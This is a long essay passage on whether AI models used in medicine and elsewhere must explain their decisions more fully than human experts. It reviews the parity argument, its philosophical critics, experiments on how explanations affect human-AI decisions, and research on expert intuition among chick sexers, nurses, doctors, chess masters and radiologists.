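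Buckner also separates the question of what caused a decision from the question of whether it was correct. People tend to confuse the two because they assume that when they justify a decision, they are reporting its causes. A justification can, however, be unrelated to the causes. For example, the designers of software that comments on a network's moves in the video game Frogger collected remarks from people playing the game and trained the software to attach similar remarks to the network's moves. Users preferred these to more causally accurate explanations, although nothing connected the remarks to what had caused the moves. The explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend could also fail to reflect the causes of a decision.

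*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends Buckner's charge to language models. It suggests that researchers underrate these models because they reasonably want to avoid crediting them with human abilities on thin evidence. It recommends careful testing to avoid both mistakes.

Buckner's argument concerns only whether the comparison between networks and people is fair, and Buckner says there may be good reasons to demand more of networks. The argument therefore supports the premise that some models are no more opaque than experts, but leaves open whether some other difference between them matters.

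### From "often mistaken" to "never clearer"

Zerilli and colleagues, like Buckner, rely on psychological evidence that people are frequently wrong about why they did something. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that human decisions are not more transparent than algorithmic ones. The evidence may support this as a general rule, but it does not show that human decisions are never more transparent, because people who are often wrong about their reasons may also often be right.

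Suppose a radiologist refers a patient because a nodule has grown from 6 to 9 millimetres since last year, and the hospital's guideline calls for referral when growth exceeds 2 millimetres. A colleague can check the measurements and the guideline, and can be fairly confident that the growth was the reason. A few minutes later, the radiologist judges that the next patient's scan simply looks wrong, so the same person has made one transparent judgment and one opaque one.

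Evidence about people alone also can't show how they compare with models. If radiologists correctly named their main reason a hypothetical 60% of the time, they would be more transparent than a model whose explanations were right 40% of the time and less transparent than one whose explanations were right 80% of the time. The psychological evidence is a good objection to a blanket rule that machines must always explain more than people, but it can't establish that a particular model is no more opaque than a particular radiologist.

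### Whether people overestimate how well they understand experts

Zerilli and colleagues cautiously suggest that the double standard may come from an unrealistically high estimate of human transparency. Psychologists can test part of this by asking people to rate how well they understand a decision process, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating suggests that they had overestimated their understanding.

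*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner used this method. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in an MRI scan, or use a video interview to decide whom to hire. In all three cases, people claimed to understand the human's process better than the algorithm's. Another group had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide before rating their understanding. Their ratings were lower for both, but the effect was larger for the human, and in some cases the difference between human and algorithm disappeared.

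Two further experiments suggest that people project their own thinking onto experts. When the researchers told participants that non-experts find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, participants claimed to understand the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When participants thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they claimed to understand the radiologist less well. Projection may sometimes be a good guide, since people resemble each other, but it tells participants little about a radiologist's feel for images, because they lack that feel themselves.

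*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar pattern in medicine, based on five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. A poster on an earlier version of the work (Cadario, 2020) gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how well people thought they understood the examination of skin scans for cancer.

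| Who examines the scans | Before explaining | After explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.08 | 4.52 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.99 | 3.83 | 0.16 |

People rated their understanding of the doctor higher than their understanding of the algorithm, and trying to explain the process reduced that gap from 1.09 points to 0.69. The remaining gap may be partly an illusion, or people may really know more about how a doctor examines a mole, and we can't tell which from people's ratings of their own understanding.

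In two other experiments, some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm compares a mole with harmless and cancerous ones. Without the diagram, people were more willing to use the doctor than the algorithm. With it, the gap fell from 0.57 points to 0.01 in one experiment and from 1.08 to 0.58 in the other. In the experiment where a clear gap remained, participants who saw the diagram claimed to understand the doctor and the algorithm almost equally well, so their willingness depended on more than a feeling of understanding.

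The researchers also showed Google advertisements for a skin cancer app 14,013 times. People clicked 6.36% of the time when the text explained that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, and 3.29% of the time when it said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous.

The diagram and the advertisement explained even less than Zerilli and colleagues ask for. They described a general method but gave no reason for any particular result, so they may have made people more trusting without giving them much basis for it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds.

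### Whether people ask more of algorithms

The experiments on understanding do not show that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from experts. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants rated on a five-point scale how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions even if it performed accurately. The average was 3.70 in a representative US sample and 3.68 in a British one. In another study, the typical rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a person.

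People cared most about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, but in those situations they were also more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues asked 1,344 Americans to choose a point on a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable AI and a completely explainable but inaccurate one. The average answer favoured accuracy. The House of Lords committee had the opposite priority.

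The preference was fairly weak, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have encouraged it by defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes.

Longer discussion produced a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries of 18 people that each met for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other fields they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. One reason was that explanations help people learn and improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation this way more easily than a patient with a tumour.

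The parity argument concerns cases in which accuracy is equal. *Position* (2026) surveyed people about such cases, describing an AI that reasons like a thoughtful, informed person and accurately explains how it reached its recommendation. When the alternatives were equally accurate AIs that hid their process or reasoned differently, 86.6% of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like one. Imagining one such situation is a low bar, but more than half also rated truthful explanations of the AI's actual decision process as essential or very desirable. A plausible list of reasons would not necessarily give them that.

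People who have to act on explanations do not always want them. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a lending experiment in which an AI's explanations could reveal discrimination. Participants whose pay was aligned with the lender's interests were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than participants with neutral pay. Decision makers' requests for explanations may therefore be a poor guide to what the people affected need.

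Nussberger and colleagues leave attitudes to explanations of human decisions for later research, and the juries and the 2026 survey also compared AI systems only with each other. It remains uncertain whether people ask more of algorithms because of the illusion that they understand experts. Lawmakers may also have reasons for a stricter rule that are unrelated to this illusion.

Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of humans and machines change when they have both in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a preregistered survey experiment with more than 11,000 Europeans. People who first thought about AI making hiring decisions became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who first thought about such discrimination became less worried about AI. The survey did not cover explanations,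 but if the same effect holds for them, part of the double standard may disappear when people consider the expert and the model together.

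## The view that models should meet a higher standard

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people and models are about equally opaque, so both should have to meet the same modest standard of explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people, even though people can't report what goes on in their own brains. They call this a justified "double standard", but their argument is actually against premise 4, because they claim to have found relevant differences between the two.

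### Designs that people can inspect and change

One of their arguments for a higher standard starts from a principle that Zerilli and colleagues also accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as possible if the burden is small. Engineers can often explain how the parts of an algorithm work together because they built it, whereas neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the wiring of a brain produces a particular belief or intention. Under this principle, the makers of an algorithm should therefore provide a design explanation, but a human decision maker need not.

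Engineers can also change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a colleague's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides.

Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft had software that automatically adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down.

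A reasons explanation would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is accurate, but it would not help anyone prevent the next crash, because many different designs could have produced the same "belief". The design explanation is that one faulty sensor was enough to bring down the aircraft, so the remedy is a design in which no single sensor can do so.

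Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. Some people with a neurological disorder swear involuntarily, and the disorder explains this much better than a wish to insult anyone. But such explanations are often unavailable for people. In a footnote, they mention another possible difference, which is that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive scrutiny. This difference would remain even if neuroscientists learned to read brains.

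### What the aircraft example supports

Engineers had written the rules in the aircraft's software, so investigators could discover its dependence on one sensor by studying the design. The makers of a deep learning model that reads chest scans have no such rules to study.

A model's makers know which scans they used to train it, who labelled them, and what score triggers an alert. Faults can also come from these choices. In the pneumonia case, the network's misleading prediction came from records of asthma patients who had received extra care. The argument therefore gives hospitals good reason to ask how the makers built and tested a model, but it doesn't show that the makers could explain an individual output.

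Explanations that give reasons can also reveal more than the example suggests. A pilot who misjudged the angle might say, "I went by that one gauge," which is an ordinary reason. A sensitivity explanation, one of the styles that Zerilli and colleagues favour, could show that the software would not have moved the nose if that one sensor had given a different reading. This would expose the weakness without describing the software's inner workings. It would not explain why the designers gave one sensor so much weight, but that is a question about the designers' reasons.

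Being able to inspect a system does not mean people should do so whatever the drawbacks. Günther and Kasirzadeh present the higher standard only as a default, which serious enough drawbacks can override. The drawbacks depend on the kind of inspection. Testing a finished network on altered scans takes time and money but leaves its accuracy unchanged. Replacing it with a simpler model that people can read may lead to more missed cancers, and London would then ask what the patients gain in return.

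The makers' responsibility does not settle the matter either, because a drug company can meet its responsibility for a drug like lithium through careful trials. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, also use responsibility to defend a higher standard, though they deny that it is a double standard. They note that doctors often use heuristics, quick rules that ignore some of the evidence. A doctor can abandon such a rule and order more tests, and so can take responsibility for relying on it. They think a diagnostic model is like a heuristic that the doctor cannot abandon, because the model usually supplies the data for the diagnosis.

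That is true of a clinic where nobody looks at the scans the model clears, but not of a radiologist who reads each scan before seeing the model's output and is free to ignore it. In any case, Kempt and colleagues would apply most of the higher standard when a regulator certifies the model, much as regulators approve drugs for their effects. A model would have to outperform people to be certified. They therefore ask for more evidence about models in general, but not for a full explanation of each diagnosis.

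### Models whose reasons nobody can put into words

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns models for which even a reasons explanation is unavailable. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures. It receives 1,200 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each giving the colour of one pixel, and combines them into more complex quantities. One quantity that strongly affects the answer is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

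Some quantities inside a network correspond to an edge or a colour pattern, but this one corresponds to nothing people have a word for. An input influence explanation could show only that the quantity mattered a great deal. A sensitivity explanation might be that the answer would have changed from "no dog" to "dog" if the second pixel had been blue. That could be true of this picture, but the same pixel might make no difference in the next one.

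In Dennett's account, people may ascribe a belief to a system only if doing so helps them predict its behavior. A "belief" about the second pixel fails this test. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper black box". Other software might translate the quantity into ordinary terms, such as "the ears", but nobody can check the translation because nobody knows what the quantity represents. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must rely on design explanations for these networks until researchers have better tools.

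But the formula is already part of a design explanation, and it is the part nobody understands. A general account of how the engineers built and trained the network is easier to follow, but it is the same for every picture, so it cannot explain why the network detected a dog in this one.

The dog example shows that some models fail even the modest standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose. A hospital that required brief reasons from everyone could reject such a model without holding it to a higher standard than its staff. But it would also have to reject the judgment of a radiologist who can say only that a scan looks wrong, since what the radiologist's brain is responding to may be just as hard to name. The example is therefore a better argument for holding both people and models to a minimum standard than for holding models to a higher one.

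### Knowing when to override

A more practical argument for explanations starts from the fact that models in hospitals usually advise doctors, who make the decisions. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) object that London infers too quickly that an accurate model will benefit patients. The benefit also depends on what doctors do with the advice, so a less accurate model that doctors understand may lead to better care. Hatherley and colleagues add that always putting accuracy first could be a "lethal prejudice" too.

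In a hypothetical case, a doctor and a model each judge whether the same 1,000 patients have a disease. The doctor judges 800 correctly and the model 900, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 260 patients. The model is correct on 180 of these and the doctor on 80.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original judgment | 800 |
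| Overrides the model half the time, at random | 850 |
| Always follows the model | 900 |
| Overrides 60 of the model's 80 errors and 20 of its 180 correct answers | 940 |

A doctor can improve on the model only by telling its errors from its correct answers. A track record gives the model's average accuracy, but the doctor cannot use it to tell which answers are wrong. An explanation might help with this. If it shows that the model flagged a shadow because of a metal clip left by an earlier operation, a doctor who recognises the clip can dismiss the warning.

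Buijsman (2026) develops the same argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* and describes experiments in which accurate advice did not lead to accurate decisions. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and those with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

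People can also trust a model too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, especially if they find it opaque. Designers may then do more good with a model that doctors will use, even if the doctors' preference is a prejudice. This is sensible advice for designers, but it does not show that doctors are right to distrust opaque models.

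London has a good answer to the general argument, because the trials he proposes would test the doctor and the model together. Buijsman concedes that concern for results gives no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better results despite these problems. The argument therefore shows that a hospital needs the track record of its doctors working with the model, which may be much worse than the record of the model alone.

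The argument also does not automatically separate models from human experts. A family doctor who receives a radiologist's opinion also needs to know when to doubt it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the recipients less accurate under either label. An expert who can give no reasons poses the same difficulty as a model that gives none, although a doctor can call most experts and ask for their reasons.

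### Whether explanations help in practice

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers gave ten correct suggestions to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures do not show how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in hospitals.

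Explanations would support the argument from use if they helped people resist such errors without making them reject good advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who were not car dealers, asking them to judge whether used cars were overpriced. All of them received advice from a language model that was correct for 75% of the cars, and half also saw its explanations.

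| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The small fall in the second row could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because people followed the advice more often and it was usually right. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Even the most successful group was right only 66.9% of the time and would have done better by always agreeing with the model.

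Research in medicine has found similar results. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite evidence that the mere appearance of an explanation can increase trust, even if its content is random.

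Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes how saliency maps can mislead doctors. When a map highlights part of a lung scan, doctors are likely to assume that the model responded to what they would have noticed there themselves. The map then seems to confirm their reasoning, even when the model was responding to something irrelevant.

Doctors can sometimes catch an AI's errors without much help from explanations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed 38 intensive-care physicians treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe AI recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking data from half of them showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than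 at safe ones, but looked no more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the physicians could probably recognise them from their own training. Because the study didn't compare explained with unexplained advice, it can't show what the explanations contributed.

Some results are more encouraging. Buijsman cites two studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answer easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. In a third study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, even after the chatbot became less accurate.

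*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that explanations helped people understand radiology reports even when both they and the AI had initially been wrong. Seeing why the AI had given its wrong answer moved them towards the correct answer.

An explanation may also work as a warning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. Participants made slightly fairer decisions and performed better when they saw figures that supposedly measured the AI's bias than when they saw only its recommendations. The figures came from a random number generator, so they taught participants nothing about a real model, but may have made them more careful.

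Buijsman thinks the negative results are weak evidence about the value of real understanding. In several of the studies, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the AI would do next, which suggests that the explanations had not made it any less opaque to them. This reading is plausible and can be tested. If it is right, explanations that do improve people's predictions should also help them override the AI's errors. For now, a regulator that demanded only explanations could easily get ones that increase people's trust without improving their judgment. It would do better to require evidence that a particular explanation helps doctors catch the model's mistakes.

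Clinicians do not always do better by overriding an AI more often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. In the 104 where they rejected it, only 31.7% of their final diagnoses were correct. An explanation that only encouraged these clinicians to trust their own judgment would have helped them little.

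### Separating the model's work from the doctor's

Buijsman would allow opaque models in important decisions, but would give them a task other than producing a verdict for people to approve or correct. For example, one system for sepsis suggests which tests would most reduce a doctor's uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the model.

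In a Swedish breast cancer study, a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and either could flag it for follow-up. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did. A woman could still be called back solely because of the AI's opaque score, which may cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary tests, but the final diagnosis depended on further tests.

Some decisions are harder to divide in this way. Holm discusses an opaque model that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the model is and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment should work better for her than a less drastic one. Holm argues that when doctors and patients decide together, a validated model is not enough, because the patient needs reasons she can weigh against her own values. She would need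 them just as much if a surgeon made the recommendation, so this is another standard that a hospital could apply to both surgeons and models.

Scott Hill argues that human errors are easier to foresee than those of models. Other critics point out that a person can answer for a judgment, and that people who state their reasons commit themselves to acting on them in future. These alleged differences between experts and models do not depend on how doctors combine advice with their own judgment.

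## What experts can do without being able to say how

London, Zerilli and colleagues, and most of their critics accept premise 1, that some expert judgment is opaque. Writers who defend it tend to cite the same few experts: radiologists, doctors and nurses with a hunch, chess masters, and chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that chick sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide, and compares them with chess masters, wine tasters and expert diagnosticians.

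An expert who says "I just know" might still be able to explain the judgment with help from a skilled interviewer, or the basis of the judgment might be impossible for anyone to put into words. The difference matters to the comparison with AI because other people can check, teach and correct whatever the expert manages to explain. An expert whose skill was entirely beyond words would be much more like a neural network whose workings nobody can read.

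### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the comb appear only after a month. Professional sexers therefore open the chick's vent and spend about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. They sort around 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right.

The difference is very hard for an outsider to see. Before the experiment reported in Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, the psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at published pictures of the bead on and off for almost two decades without working out how to tell males from females.

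The two researchers then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. When they compared these areas, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. They then wrote a short instruction with a few drawings, which took about a minute to read. It told people where to look and described the male bead as round like a ball and the female one as pointed or flat.

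They tested the instruction on 36 people with no experience of chick sexing, who at first sorted 60.5% of the pictures correctly. Those who then read the instruction got 84% right on a second attempt, while those who tried again without it did slightly worse than before. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures.

The instruction also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Before reading it, their mistakes had little in common with the professionals' (a correlation of 0.21 across the pictures). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the novices were now using much the same cue as the professionals.

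One minute of reading did not turn the novices into professionals. They had learned nothing about handling a chick, and the pictures they were tested on came from a study of rare and difficult types. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can press on the bead to see how its shape changes, which is impossible with a photograph. At least one photograph made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong.

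The professionals said they needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and several years to learn all the rare types, for which the simple rule often fails. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of labelled pictures could speed this up. Some of the skill may therefore be easier to show than to describe, but other people could still inspect and correct such an album.

The sexers had always been able to describe some of what they saw. They said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. A skill taught this way can seem impossible to put into words simply because nobody has needed to write it down.

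### Nurses' hunches about premature babies

In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter described nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. After interviewing them in detail about particular babies, the researchers could list the signs, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

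The nurses' skill lay in interpreting signs as well as noticing them. In one incident, two nurses noticed the same signs in a baby but came to different conclusions. An interviewer therefore has to find out which signs a nurse saw and what the nurse thought they meant taken together.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same interview technique, the critical decision method, to study how nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of the bowel dies. It mostly affects very small babies and kills 20–40% of those who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system.

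Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones for an hour and a half to two hours each. The interviewer first asked about an incident in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease. Together they drew up a timeline and went through what the nurse had noticed, suspected and done at each point. The interviewer then asked about a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease and one in which the nurse had missed it. Across all the incidents, Militello identified 117 points at which a nurse's view of the situation had changed.

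Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. From the interviews, Militello was able to put together a rough sequence:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling abdomen or traces of blood in the stool, make the nurse start looking for others.
- Two or more of these signs, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, usually lead the nurse to call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
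- A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means the baby needs attention immediately.

A new nurse could learn this sequence, and a doctor could ask which of the signs were present. But one of the listed signs of infection is the "look of the baby". After two hours of questioning, the nurses had named this impression but had not described it in a way that a newcomer could use.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced and less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the necessary strategies. The interviews may instead have captured what all competent nurses can describe and missed whatever makes the best ones better. The study did not measure how accurately either group detected the disease, so it could not settle which explanation is right.

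Militello also did not give the sequence to new nurses to see whether they detected the disease earlier. Biederman and Shiffrar ran that kind of test, so they have stronger evidence that they captured part of the skill in words. Nurses may also remember signs that had not prompted their suspicion, which is a problem for anyone who relies on people's accounts of their own judgments.

### Doctors' gut feeling about sick children

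*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) studied 3,890 children and teenagers who saw a primary care doctor in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, a gut feeling counted even if the doctor was unsure why they had it.

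The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not severely ill, but six of them later went to hospital with a serious infection. The breakdown below follows from the published figures.

| Doctor's feeling | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The feeling was about 25 times as common among the children with a serious infection as among the others. About 4% of the children who prompted it turned out to be seriously ill, compared with roughly 0.1% of the rest. This is impressive for a feeling that went against the doctor's own assessment, but it rests on only two of the six seriously ill children. With so few cases, the true share of serious infections that gut feeling would catch could plausibly lie between about 4% and 78%.

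The researchers compared the children's recorded symptoms with the doctors' reports of gut feeling, and could identify what went with the feeling even when the doctor could not. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, the strongest triggers were a history of convulsions, the parents' concern and the child's appearance, while breathing and drowsiness also mattered. A doctor could write down all of these observations, so a doctor who cannot explain a feeling may still be reacting to signs that other people can check. But a statistical link does not prove that a particular doctor was reacting to a particular sign.

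A larger study in England suggests that the feeling may add little to such signs. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* describes 518 clinicians who assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians were more likely to have a gut feeling when a child had signs such as wheezing, pallor or rapid breathing, or when the parents reported severe illness. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the feeling no longer helped to predict which children would come back with a worse illness. It may have mostly summed up what the clinicians had already recorded. But clinicians also prescribed more antibiotics and sent more children to hospital when they had a gut feeling, which may have prevented some of the illnesses it would otherwise have predicted.

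This gut feeling may not be an expert skill. In the Belgian study, less experienced doctors reported it more often than senior ones, and HealthDay's *Doctors' Intuition May Be Key to Spotting Infections in Kids* says it was no more accurate in experienced doctors. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that gut feeling had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when it came from trainee paediatricians. In that study, a doctor's sense of reassurance was more useful, because it helped predict that a child had no such infection.

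Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend responding to the feeling, even if nobody can explain it, with a full examination, further tests or advice from a more experienced doctor. This is one of the better medical precedents for the parity argument, since a hospital could respond in the same way to an unexplained alert from a model. However, the precedent only covers investigating further, not treating a child because of an unexplained judgment.

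### Chess masters

In a paper on intuition in nursing, Gobet and Chassy mention chess masters who seem to understand a position almost instantly. They think there is good evidence that such intuition is real, though some critics have found it too much like magic.

Some of the earliest evidence came from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players, including several grandmasters, to think aloud while choosing a move. The grandmasters did not look much further ahead than other strong players, but they considered better moves. The best players could also reconstruct a position from memory almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

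William Chase and Herbert Simon developed this into a better-known experiment in 1973. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds. The master remembered by far the most pieces. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, so it did not come from better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces. They tested only three people, but many later experiments have found a large advantage for strong players on real positions.

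Fast games also suggest that chess players rely heavily on recognition. In blitz chess, a player may have only five minutes for the whole game and can't calculate many possibilities. Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that players' results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their chess ratings. Most of the difference in skill between players therefore seems to remain when they have very little time to think.

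A chess master's judgment is opaque in the sense that the master recognises thousands of patterns but could not list them all, and may not know why a certain move came to mind. But the master can usually defend the move by giving a line of play, such as "if Black takes the knight, White checks on the back rank and wins the queen." A competent club player can then set up the board and look for a better reply without knowing how the master first noticed the move.

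This makes chess the weakest of the usual examples. De Groot's own evidence consisted largely of masters explaining what they were considering. A better example would be a master who prefers one quiet position to another but cannot show a forced advantage, although even that master can often point to a weak pawn or a badly placed bishop.

A modern chess program's moves can be defended in the same way. Many programs use an opaque neural network to evaluate positions, but they also display the line of play they predict. Neither a radiologist nor a model that reads scans can settle a disagreement about a shadow this way, because a scan has no sequence of moves to play out.

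### Radiologists' first glimpse

Radiologists sometimes say of an image, "I just know it's bad," a researcher who studied their first impressions told the Boston radio station WBUR (2016). To find out whether they were right, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested 49 radiologists who specialised in breast imaging.

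Each radiologist saw a mammogram, or part of one, for half a second. An outline of the breast then replaced it in most of the experiments. The radiologist clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality and then rated how abnormal the image had seemed. Half the original cases had subtle abnormalities and half were normal.

The usual measure of success in these experiments is d′ ("d-prime"), which reflects how well people separate abnormal images from normal ones, apart from any general tendency to call images abnormal. A d′ of zero means they are guessing. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) gives the table's values for this and an earlier experiment. The last column converts each d′ into the share of correct answers expected from someone who sees equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and favours neither answer.

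| What the radiologists saw | d′ | Expected share right |
|---|---|---|
| A breast with an abnormality, for half a second | 1.16 | 72% |
| The same patients' other breast, for half a second | about 0.6 | 62% |
| A small patch of tissue without the abnormality, for half a second | about 0.4 | 58% |
| Whole mammograms in a separate laboratory test, with normal viewing | 1.9 | 83% |

The second row is the most surprising, because those images contained no visible abnormality. The radiologists also could not say where the problem was. In the first experiment, when an image did contain an abnormal area, 21% of their clicks landed in it, compared with 18% expected by chance. They were apparently responding to something spread throughout the tissue.

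Evans and colleagues ruled out some explanations. The radiologists still did better than chance when they saw only one breast, so they did not need to compare the two sides. Their ratings were almost unrelated to breast density as judged by other radiologists. They did nearly as well with images containing only fine detail as with complete images, but much worse when the fine detail was missing. Raat and colleagues say the exact features behind the impression are still unknown.

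Radiologists can get this impression even before a cancer is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was diagnosed only at a later screening. Some of these images had no visible sign of cancer, and the typical radiologist would rate one of those as more suspicious than a normal image about 55% of the time, a real but very small improvement on the 50% expected from guessing.

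Looking longer does not seem to improve the first impression much. Raat and colleagues gave one group of radiologists half a second per image. They let another group look for as long as they liked, but told them to rely on their first impression and not search the image. The second group took about five and a half seconds per image and did not do consistently better. Untrained people did no better than chance in either condition, so the ability depends on experience.

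A single radiologist's first impression of a mammogram is not very reliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the typical reader agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.52, and different readers agreed with each other at only 0.31. Yet when the researchers averaged all 39 ratings for each image, the averages from the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96. The readers were clearly responding to something in the images, although each of them often missed it.

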